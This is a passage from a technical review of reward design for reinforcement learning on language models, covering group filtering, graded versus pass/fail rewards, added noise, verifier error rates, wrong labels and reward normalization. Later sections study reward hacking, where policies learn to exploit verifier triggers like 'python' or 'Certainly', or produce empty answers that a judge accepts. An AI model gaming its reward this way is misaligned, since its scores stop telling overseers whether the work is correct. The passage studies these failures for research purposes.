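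The extra sampling can still be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many answers to one problem a developer must sample, on average, to see both a success and a failure. If the first answer is right, the wait for a wrong one averages $1/(1-p)$ further samples, and if it is wrong, the wait for a right one averages $1/p$. Together this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1,$$

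or 3 samples at a success rate of 50%, 10 at 10% and 100 at 1%. DAPO samples whole groups and moves on to other problems instead of persisting with one, but the cost of a mixed group is similar: at a 1% success rate, about 13 groups of eight. Published learning curves can hide this cost, because they usually count learning steps, and the number of sampling steps may be five times as large.

Filtering also changes which problems the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that very hard and nearly solved problems rarely produce a group with both right and wrong answers, so the batch ends up with mostly medium-difficulty problems. It instead samples more answers to the hard problems. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops at the first right answer. If no right answer appears, it inserts one from earlier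 in training. This gives the group a right answer to compare with the wrong ones, but it may be an answer that the current policy would hardly ever produce.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a subtler objection. It proves that on hard problems, filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers, and concludes that the policy learns to avoid particular mistakes more than to repeat successes. For example, at a 1% success rate, a wrong answer in a group of eight has a 6.8% chance of appearing with at least one right answer. Removing the uniform groups, where wrong answers had zero advantage, therefore multiplies their average advantage by about 15, while the average for right answers stays almost the same.

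However, filtering also removes most of the wrong answers from the batch, which exactly offsets the larger average. For any problem, filtering increases the total push on wrong answers and on right answers by the same factor, because it doesn't change the advantages inside a mixed group. The theorem therefore doesn't show that filtering changes the direction of learning on a problem.

Other training runs had less favourable results than ByteDance's. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with filtering did worse than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove all the right answers to a problem and leave only poor ones to compare. But DAPO keeps or drops whole groups, so either the paper's implementation differed or something else caused the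 worse result.

### The same reward, graded and cut

Ramasubramanian and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of graded and pass/fail rewards, using a box-drawing task. The graded reward was *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The group trained one policy on the IoU itself and two on pass/fail versions, one that gave 1 for an IoU above 0.5 and one that gave 1 for an IoU above 0.75. They kept all other settings the same.

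The training method was also the same in substance. Tail-likelihood reinforcement learning (TailRL) treats a graded reward as a collection of pass/fail tests, one for each threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and maximizes the average log-probability of passing them:

$$J_{\text{tail}}(\theta)=\int_0^1\log\Pr_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)>\tau\big]\,d\tau.$$

With a pass/fail reward, all these tests are identical, and the objective becomes the log-probability of success. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which each policy's box exceeded a given IoU.

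| Reward in training | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 | IoU above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Cut at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Cut at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Each pass/fail reward did as well as the graded one at its own threshold and much worse at higher thresholds. Once a box passes the threshold, improving it further doesn't increase the reward. Sampling more boxes per image didn't close the gap, which is consistent with the reward lacking the information needed to improve boxes that already pass.

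This result is only partly about smoothness. Making the reward pass/fail creates ties between boxes of different quality, and the definition of accuracy counts ties as errors, so the pass/fail versions are also less accurate measures of IoU. If the designer needs only an IoU above 0.75, a threshold at 0.75 loses no relevant information. The jump in reward at the threshold did no visible harm itself in this experiment.

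Graded rewards have a different benefit on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds at first. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to mark points and draw lines on charts before answering questions about them. One version of the reward gave full credit for a mark within 10 pixels of the right place and nothing otherwise. The other fell linearly from 1 at the right place to 0 at a distance set by the size of the image. The model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per sample with the pass/fail reward and 0.643 times with the graded one. Its accuracy on the ChartQA-Pro benchmark was 37.9% with the pass/fail reward and 39.1% with the graded one.

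The two rewards differ in tolerance as well as shape. On a square chart 512 pixels wide, the graded reward gives some credit to any point within 181 pixels of the target. A point placed at random has a 39% chance of falling that close to a target in the centre, compared with 0.12% for the pass/fail reward's 10-pixel window. A group of 16 such attempts would include a hit in the narrow window about 2% of the time. Much of the increase in tool use could therefore come from the wider tolerance, and a pass/fail reward with a 181-pixel window might have produced some of it.

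*GUI-G²* (2025) reports a larger gain, 5.9%, in a task much like the button example, in which a model has to locate an element on a screen. It compares a reward that falls off along a bell curve with three pass/fail rewards: one for a predicted centre inside the target, one for an IoU above 0.5, and a combination of the two. Training was erratic with the pass/fail rewards, while with the bell curve the error fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels.

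The paper attributes the difference to a sudden drop in reward at the edge of the target, where "gradient information vanishes". But the policy gradient doesn't use the slope of the reward there. A more likely reason is that the pass/fail rewards give a near miss and a large miss the same score. Training was especially inefficient under the strictest of the three requirements, an IoU above 0.5, which fits this explanation.

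A graded score can also soften a rule that would otherwise penalize good outputs abruptly. The ByteDance recipe limits answers to 20,480 tokens. It starts subtracting from the reward at 16,384 tokens, and the deduction grows linearly to 1 at the limit, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. However, the previous run ignored overlong answers, so the increase doesn't show whether a gradual penalty works better than a sudden one.

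### When graded scores aren't enough

A graded reward ensures that most groups produce an update, but the update may not lead to the best outputs. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this with a small language model that navigated a maze. Half of the reward was for getting closer to the goal and half was for reaching it, and only a shortest path earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the policies found a shortest path in 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts.

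GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, both failed to learn reliably from the weakest starting policies. With groups of 4 to 256 attempts, GRPO hardly improved one policy that had an initial success rate of 0.024%, and RLOO never found a shortest path from it. The outputs of both methods lost their variety within a few hundred training steps. Partial credit gave these policies something to learn from, but not enough for them to reach the goal by a shortest path.

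TailRL did learn from groups of 16 or more, because it weights the same scores differently. At every threshold, the outputs that pass share one unit of credit equally, so an output that passes alone gets all of it. With the rewards of a group sorted from lowest to highest, the weights are

$$\omega_i=\omega_{i-1}+\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{G-i+1},\qquad \omega_0=r_0=0.$$

If four outputs have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of −0.325, −0.125, +0.075 and +0.375. The TailRL weights, after subtracting their mean, are −0.175, −0.108, −0.008 and +0.292. The plain advantages make the third output more likely, while the TailRL weights make it slightly less likely and raise the probability of only the best output.

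The difference was largest in a task where the model had to make C++ programs run faster. An incorrect program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed-up over the original, so copying the original reliably earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of the outputs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the original. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92 with the same amount of training, although more of its programs failed.

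Copying isn't reward hacking here, because an unchanged program does run at the original speed. It resembles the case that Shang and colleagues constructed, in which a common mediocre output draws probability away from a rare excellent one. A graded reward can cause this by giving the mediocre output partial credit. A pass/fail reward that required a real speed-up would give copying no reward, but few groups might then contain a success. The choice between the two rewards depends on how often the policy already produces the best outputs and whether it can exploit partial credit.

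### Adding noise to pass/fail scores

Graded rewards need a measure of partial success, which maths answers often lack. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to smooth pass/fail scores without one. The method samples a group of outputs, scores them as usual, adds independent zero-mean random noise to each score and computes the GRPO advantages from the noisy scores. In the main experiments, the noise is either uniform between −5% and +5% of the maximum score or normal with the same standard deviation.

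The table gives the test accuracy of Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion parameters, in per cent, with plain GRPO and with evenly spread noise.

| Dataset | Before training | Plain, 1,000 steps | Plain, 9,000 steps | Noise, 1,000 steps | Noise, 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 85.70 | 89.07 | 89.16 | 90.76 |
| MATH | 39 | 47.86 | 48.01 | 50.02 | 51.96 |
| Geometry3K | 40.43 | 40.60 | 43.10 | 43.37 | 44.36 |

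On all three datasets, 1,000 steps with noise gave a better result than 9,000 steps without it, which the paper summarizes as similar performance in about a tenth of the steps. Only GSM8K shows a difference in speed, because the run without noise improved steadily only on that dataset. On MATH, the run without noise peaked at 49.46% after 2,000 steps and then declined, so the noise changed the level that training reached. On Geometry3K, the run without noise moved up and down by several points, and each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points because the test set has 601 questions.

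Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother gradients and higher reward variance. They argue that sudden changes from 0 to 1 make gradients vanish or explode, and that noise fills in the flat regions. They also cite Razin and colleagues' result that low reward variance slows learning, and add the variance of the noise to the reward variance in the formula for the minimum training time.

The first part of this explanation conflicts with the mathematics of the policy gradient. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise, then

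$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)+\varepsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

because $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the output is. Wei and colleagues prove this themselves, as evidence that the noise does no harm. But it also means that the noise leaves the expected reward exactly as smooth as it was. The name of the method refers to dithering in audio, where engineers add noise *before* rounding a signal so that the average of the rounded values preserves fine detail. Here the noise comes after the rounding to 0 or 1, when the detail has already gone.

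The argument from variance fails for a similar reason. Random noise raises the variance without indicating which output is better. Razin and colleagues' formula also assumes exact gradients, from which the noise disappears. Even if the formula applied, the predicted effect would be tiny. For a question with a success rate of 85%, the noise raises the variance from 0.1275 to 0.1283, which lowers the minimum time by about 0.2%.

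Exploding advantages aren't a convincing cause either. In a group of $G$ outputs, GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits every advantage to at most $\sqrt{G-1}$. The experiments used groups of four, so a single success among three failures gets an advantage of 1.73, and no reward can produce a larger one. The gradient spikes in the paper must have another source.

The noise does change how GRPO treats uniform groups. Suppose four answers are all wrong and the noise turns their scores into +0.03, −0.01, −0.04 and +0.02. GRPO divides these by their standard deviation, 0.027, and produces advantages of +1.10, −0.37, −1.46 and +0.73. They are as large as the advantages in a mixed group but entirely random. Smaller noise would produce advantages of the same size, because the division would scale it up. At an accuracy of 85%, at least 52% of groups of four are all right or all wrong,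 so a large share of the updates could be random and cancel out only on average.

Such pushes might help by keeping the policy's outputs varied, or by preventing long runs of zero gradients from upsetting the optimizer's step size. One of the paper's tests fits this idea. When Wei and colleagues replaced the pass/fail reward with continuous scores from a reward model, adding noise had no clear effect. They conclude that noise helps only when the reward isn't already smooth. Another possible explanation is that continuous scores rarely tie, so GRPO has almost no groups of equal scores in which to enlarge the noise.

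Two other tests suggest that random updates from uniform groups are not the whole cause of the improvement. The noise also helped with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and therefore leaves small noise small. There it raised final accuracy on GSM8K from 86.13% to as much as 87.69%. With ordinary GRPO, the amount of noise mattered. After 1,000 steps, noise of 1% gave 85.67% to 85.97%, about the same as no noise, while noise of 5% gave around 89%. If random updates were the whole cause, both amounts should have worked equally well.

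Another possible explanation for GSM8K is that noise hides trivial differences in formatting. The total reward includes small formatting scores, one of which subtracts 0.001 for each extra character after the answer. When four answers are equally correct, plain GRPO can turn these differences into full-size advantages unless there is enough noise to hide them. This would explain why the amount of noise matters, but it can't explain the gains on datasets with simpler rewards unless their formatting scores had a similar effect.

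Some of the gain may also reflect a weak baseline. The group trained small add-on matrices instead of the full models, and plain GRPO sometimes barely improved accuracy. For example, Llama-3.2-3B went from 73.62% to 74.04% on GSM8K in 9,000 steps. With noise, it reached about 76%. Earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, so the gains on Llama and Mistral models are evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

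The paper gives no error bars, and two of its tables conflict on which kind of noise produced the best GSM8K result. In a comparison with DAPO's filtering, the figures for plain GRPO match those for the reward model in another table at every checkpoint, so the comparison is hard to trust. Repeated runs with larger groups would be a good test, because ties are rarer there. Adding noise only to uniform groups, and then only to mixed ones, would show where any benefit comes from.

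## Random errors and exploitable errors in the reward

The noise that Wei and colleagues deliberately added averages zero for every output, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. A verifier that gets some verdicts wrong changes the expected update, because its errors can only lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong ones. Random errors mostly slow learning. If the errors depend on something the policy can produce, training can make them more frequent until the reward hardly measures correctness.

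### How random flips shrink the update

Let $a$ be the rate of *false positives*, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the rate of *false negatives*, the share of right answers that it rejects. Write $r^*$ for the true score (0 or 1) and $\tilde r$ for the verifier's score. If errors depend only on whether the answer is right,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*.$$

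A wrong answer earns $a$ on average and a right one earns $1-b$. The baseline removes the constant $a$, which is the same for every output, so the expected update is the clean update multiplied by

$$J=1-a-b.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A verifier that reverses 30% of its verdicts in both directions gives right answers an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3, so $J$ is 0.4. The average update still points in the right direction but is only 40% as long as it would be without the errors. If the verifier reverses 50% in both directions, $J$ is 0 and the policy has nothing to learn from. The same is true if it accepts 90% of all answers, whether right or wrong. If $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse.

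A higher learning rate can make up for a shorter update, but it also enlarges the gradient noise. For a policy that succeeds half the time, symmetric flips shrink the signal to 40% of its original size but leave the standard deviation of the scores at 0.5. Estimating the update's direction as accurately as without the flips therefore takes about $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25, times as many outputs.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor to $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and the noisy scores. When 30% of scores are flipped at random, this is 0.40 at a success rate of 50%, 0.25 at 10% and 0.09 at 1%. Without noise, GRPO enlarges the updates on hard problems because it divides by a small $\sigma$. Random flips raise the standard deviation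 on those problems, which removes most of that enlargement.

### Training with random flips

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for a whole training run. For a policy with one parameter and success rate $p$, trained with GRPO at learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

As long as $J$ is positive, $p$ keeps rising toward 1, so noise affects how long learning takes but not the final result. The group tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping the unit test results. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs.

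| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ correctly predicted the direction of learning. The noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show whether they would have caught up.

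False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formula for the last stage of learning, but that formula predicts *faster* convergence when there are no false negatives, the opposite of the result. The formula also describes policies that are nearly always right, whereas the policies in the experiment solved about a fifth of the problems at best. The factor $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ explains the difference better. At a success rate of 12.8%, it is 0.52 with false negatives alone and 0.23 with false positives alone. False positives also produce random updates from groups in which every answer is wrong, which should produce no update. If the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers, about 94% of groups of eight wrong answers contain both accepted and rejected ones.

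Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that training can tolerate a lot of random noise in the reward. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems with PPO and reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, which makes $J$ only 0.2, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without noise. With 50% reversed, $J$ is 0 and training failed, as expected.

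However, much of this gain didn't require a reward for correctness. In another run, the group rewarded phrases typical of reasoning, such as "First I need to", and never checked the answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the answers grew too long for the model to finish in the space it had. If that run shows how accurate the model can get without any check of its answers, correct rewards added 5.6 points and rewards with 40% flips added 1.8, about a third as much. The model's tolerance of flipped rewards would then be less remarkable than the headline figures suggest.

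Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. The theory behind $J$ describes the average update in very small steps, so it doesn't rule out a collapse caused by gradient noise, which matters more when right answers are rare.

### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

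Lv and colleagues reversed the reward for every answer to a question because they expected flips of individual answers to do little harm. With GRPO, flips of individual answers did more harm than flips of whole groups (all the answers to a question) in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained models on short Python problems and flipped test results with a probability of 10%. The best validation reward of Qwen3 8B was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 with flips of whole groups, 0.864 with flips of all the test results of individual programs, and 0.854 with flips of single test results. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar gap, although most of these settings had only one or two runs.

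Swapping every 1 and 0 in a group's scores exactly reverses the sign of the advantages. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one, even after division by the standard deviation. Equal scores stay equal under such a swap, but flipping scores individually can break the tie and cause random updates, as deliberately added noise can. In a group of eight wrong answers, flipping each score with 10% probability makes at least one answer look right 57% of the time. If only one does, it gets an advantage of +2.65.

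With whole-group flips, performance late in training stayed within about 1 point of the clean runs up to a flip rate of 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

### When noise lowers the final result

Random noise can also lower the success rate at which training settles if there is a drift penalty. With mean-centred rewards and a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the initial odds of success by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the policy starts at 20% and $\beta$ is 0.5, the final success rate is 65% with a perfect verifier ($J=1$) and 36% with $J=0.4$. Longer training can't close that gap. But with $\beta=0.04$, as in the original GRPO run, both rates would exceed 99.9%. A limited training budget is probably the more common reason for a lower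 final success rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO and find that noise harms some models much more than others. With false positive and false negative rates of 30% and 40%, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points on a maths benchmark, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.24% to 24.87%. Their runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a drift penalty and no clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping raised the accuracy of a noisy run by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

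### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, a simple formula removes the bias:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

The corrected score $\hat r$ equals the true score on average. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on 20% of the training questions, half of them paired with deliberately corrupted answers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A small Llama model trained on its outputs scored 59.21% on school maths problems with the correction and 52.52% without it.

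This experiment used Dr. GRPO, in which the group mean already removes $a$, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$ and $\beta$ by $J$, and a developer could tune both without knowing the error rates. In a test with artificial noise, the corrected Llama run reached 71.04%, compared with 65.69% for the run on noise-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer, but the original learning rate may also have been too low for that model, or the original $\beta$ too high.

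In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so the researchers also replace this divisor with an estimate of the true standard deviation. This improved accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points in two experiments. But a version that corrects only the scores should behave exactly like no correction, and in one of these experiments it was 3.7 points worse. Unless the implementations differed in some other way, this 3.7-point difference is due to variation between runs, and it is larger than the reported gains.

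Another method, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to Cai and co-workers, needs only the false negative rate. A small model rechecks about 10% of rejected answers, and the method estimates the rate from the results. With artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the correction raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

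### Labels that are wrong every time

All these corrections assume that errors are random for a given verdict. An error in the answer key is not random, because it repeats whenever the question comes up. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that studies of random flips therefore misrepresent training with rule-based checks.

Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset behind the claim that models learn well even from wholly wrong labels. The labels were meant to be wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to maths problems, but in a first sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one, and some answers differed from the key only in form. After checking the data with language models and by hand, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of it and kept 12,769 problems with truly wrong labels.

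Training on wrong labels gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean labels, no better than rewarding any answer in the required box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The model trained on wrong labels also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts. With random numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

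The $J$ factor shows why such labels are worse than random flips. If the label is a wrong answer, the verifier rejects every right answer, so $b$ is 1, and it accepts the share $a$ of wrong answers that match the label. Hence $J=-a$, which stays at or below zero however often training repeats the question. A policy with separate parameters for each question would therefore get steadily worse on that question. A language model probably avoids this because a particular wrong answer to one question doesn't help on the next, while a habit such as boxing the answer helps on all of them.

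Five improved training methods, including the correction by Cai and co-workers and DAPO, did no better than plain GRPO when half the labels were wrong. Real labelling errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62%. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

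### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A wrong label rewards one particular answer to one question, while an error tied to a word or a style can reward the policy on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared errors of this second kind with random ones on adding and subtracting decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained two models with errors built into the verifier and measured their true accuracy afterwards. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems.

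| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score very little, but OLMo's fell by 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half its right answers. When answers containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward, the models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once every answer contained the word, they all earned the reward and learning stopped. When the rewarded word was "python", the models wrote imitation program code followed by an invented result, and almost none of their answers were right. The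 same pattern appeared across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

$J$ does not predict this collapse. The verifier never rejected a right answer, so $b$ was 0 and $J$ equalled $1-a$, which can't be negative. At the start, when few outputs contained "python", $J$ was close to 1. The formula fails because it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, whereas here the policy could learn to produce the kind that the verifier always accepted.

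To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$ as the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of those outputs and $A^*$ the advantage under a perfect verifier. It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then trained OLMo on 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

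| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to appear in good answers became more frequent and led to plateaus. A common phrase that tended to appear in bad answers caused a collapse in which the model just repeated its instructions, but a rarer one disappeared before the policy could exploit it. Similarly, "python" did no harm to a model already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word.

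The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger is rewarded. When wrong answers containing "python" were rewarded only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on the true reward, not on how often the trigger is rewarded. A simpler explanation is that if outputs with "python" are nearly always wrong, they earn 0.8 or 0.5 on average, and solving the problem earns more once the policy's success rate exceeds that figure. If the trigger is always rewarded, the average is 1, which the success rate can't exceed.

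A reward with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only those on one side of the right number. This lowered the initial error rate but also the final accuracy, particularly for OLMo, apparently because the reward now pushed all answers in one direction.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, nearly all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo instead inserted repeated words that interfered with the language detector. A policy can avoid whatever triggers a false negative and still solve the problem, unless the verifier rejects every possible answer in some subject.

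Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped. With the verifier used once every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every other step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Why studies of noise disagree

Some studies find noise harmless and others find it destructive. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies attributes most of this conflict to differences in the kind of noise. The reassuring results come from random flips, while Zhu and Kang's results come from labels that repeat the model's own mistakes. Exploitable false positives do the most damage. Some systematic errors are hard to exploit and behave much like random ones. In one study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on a stricter test by only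 0.20, and the errors didn't multiply over 800 steps.

This explanation fits the results well, but a developer can't always apply it in advance. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy and partly on luck. In one study in the survey, five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

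No statistic computed from the training rewards alone can separate progress from reward hacking. If the policy shifts to a new kind of answer and its scores rise, the scores are the same whether the verifier is right or wrong to accept those answers. Telling the two cases apart requires an independent check, such as a stricter verifier or a human reading a sample of the outputs.

### Gains from random rewards

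Some policies improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Policy-gradient theory predicts no such gain, since a random reward contributes nothing to the expected update. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition.

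One proposed cause is clipping, which in GRPO limits the change in a token's probability to a percentage of its current value and so leaves more absolute room for tokens that are already likely. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, and Qwen's tendency to reason in code happens to help with maths. Critics of this explanation calculate that the effect is too small to be the cause.

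*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes this to contamination: the model had seen the test problems before fine-tuning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Contamination may not explain everything, because non-Qwen models sometimes benefit too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards improved a Llama model on only two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual. A third explanation is that these rewards help wherever a model is already strong. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so the dispute is still open. For now, a gain by a Qwen model on an old maths benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was good.

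### Disagreement between reward models

Lv and colleagues also treated reward models' mistakes as noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net of only 4% of comparisons, but it was clearly better than the one trained with the 65% model. Unlike a random flip, however, a trained reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so a policy can find and exploit its mistakes.

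Reward models trained on the same data, with only a different random seed, still score some outputs differently. Write the score from model $i$ as

$$r_i(y)=r^*(y)+s(y)+e_i(y),$$

where $s$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is particular to one. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 outputs of equal quality, and the individual errors are independent and normally distributed. The output that scores highest with one model is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Averaging four models halves the individual error and so reduces the overrating to about 1.25 of the original standard deviations.

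A developer can also subtract a penalty for disagreement, such as by using the mean score minus the standard deviation across models. An output with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher mean (0.7) than one with three scores of 0.65, but the penalty reduces its reward to 0.42 and leaves the other at 0.65. This steers the policy away from outputs that only some of the models overrate. It also discourages good outputs that are unusual enough for the models to disagree about.

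Neither averaging nor the penalty reduces the shared error $s$, and models trained on the same preferences probably share much of it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, their errors have a correlation of about 0.44. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to nine independent judges, and nobody had tested them in reinforcement learning.

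## Reward scale, normalization and outliers

An error in a score matters more when it is large compared with the real differences between outputs. Training code usually rescales scores, and when it enlarges small differences it enlarges small errors too. The scale of a reward also affects what a policy learns if training includes a drift penalty or adds several rewards together.

### Multiplying a reward by a constant

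Multiplying every score by $c$ leaves the accuracy unchanged, multiplies the reward variance by $c^2$ and multiplies the raw policy gradient by $c$. Without a drift penalty, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $c$. The Adam optimizer cancels most of this effect because it divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size.

With a drift penalty, the constant changes the goal of training. For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is

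$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so multiplying the scores by ten is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by ten. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely, with scores of 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy then produces the higher-scoring output 73% of the time. With scores of 10 and 0, it does so 99.995% of the time. When the higher score is a mistake, the larger scale makes the policy produce the wrong output almost every time. A value of $\beta$ copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the two rewards have a similar spread.

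### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the constant $c$ but rescales each group separately. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a standard deviation of 0.112 and become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804 become the same advantages. The division multiplies differences by about 9 in the first group and by about 894 in the second.

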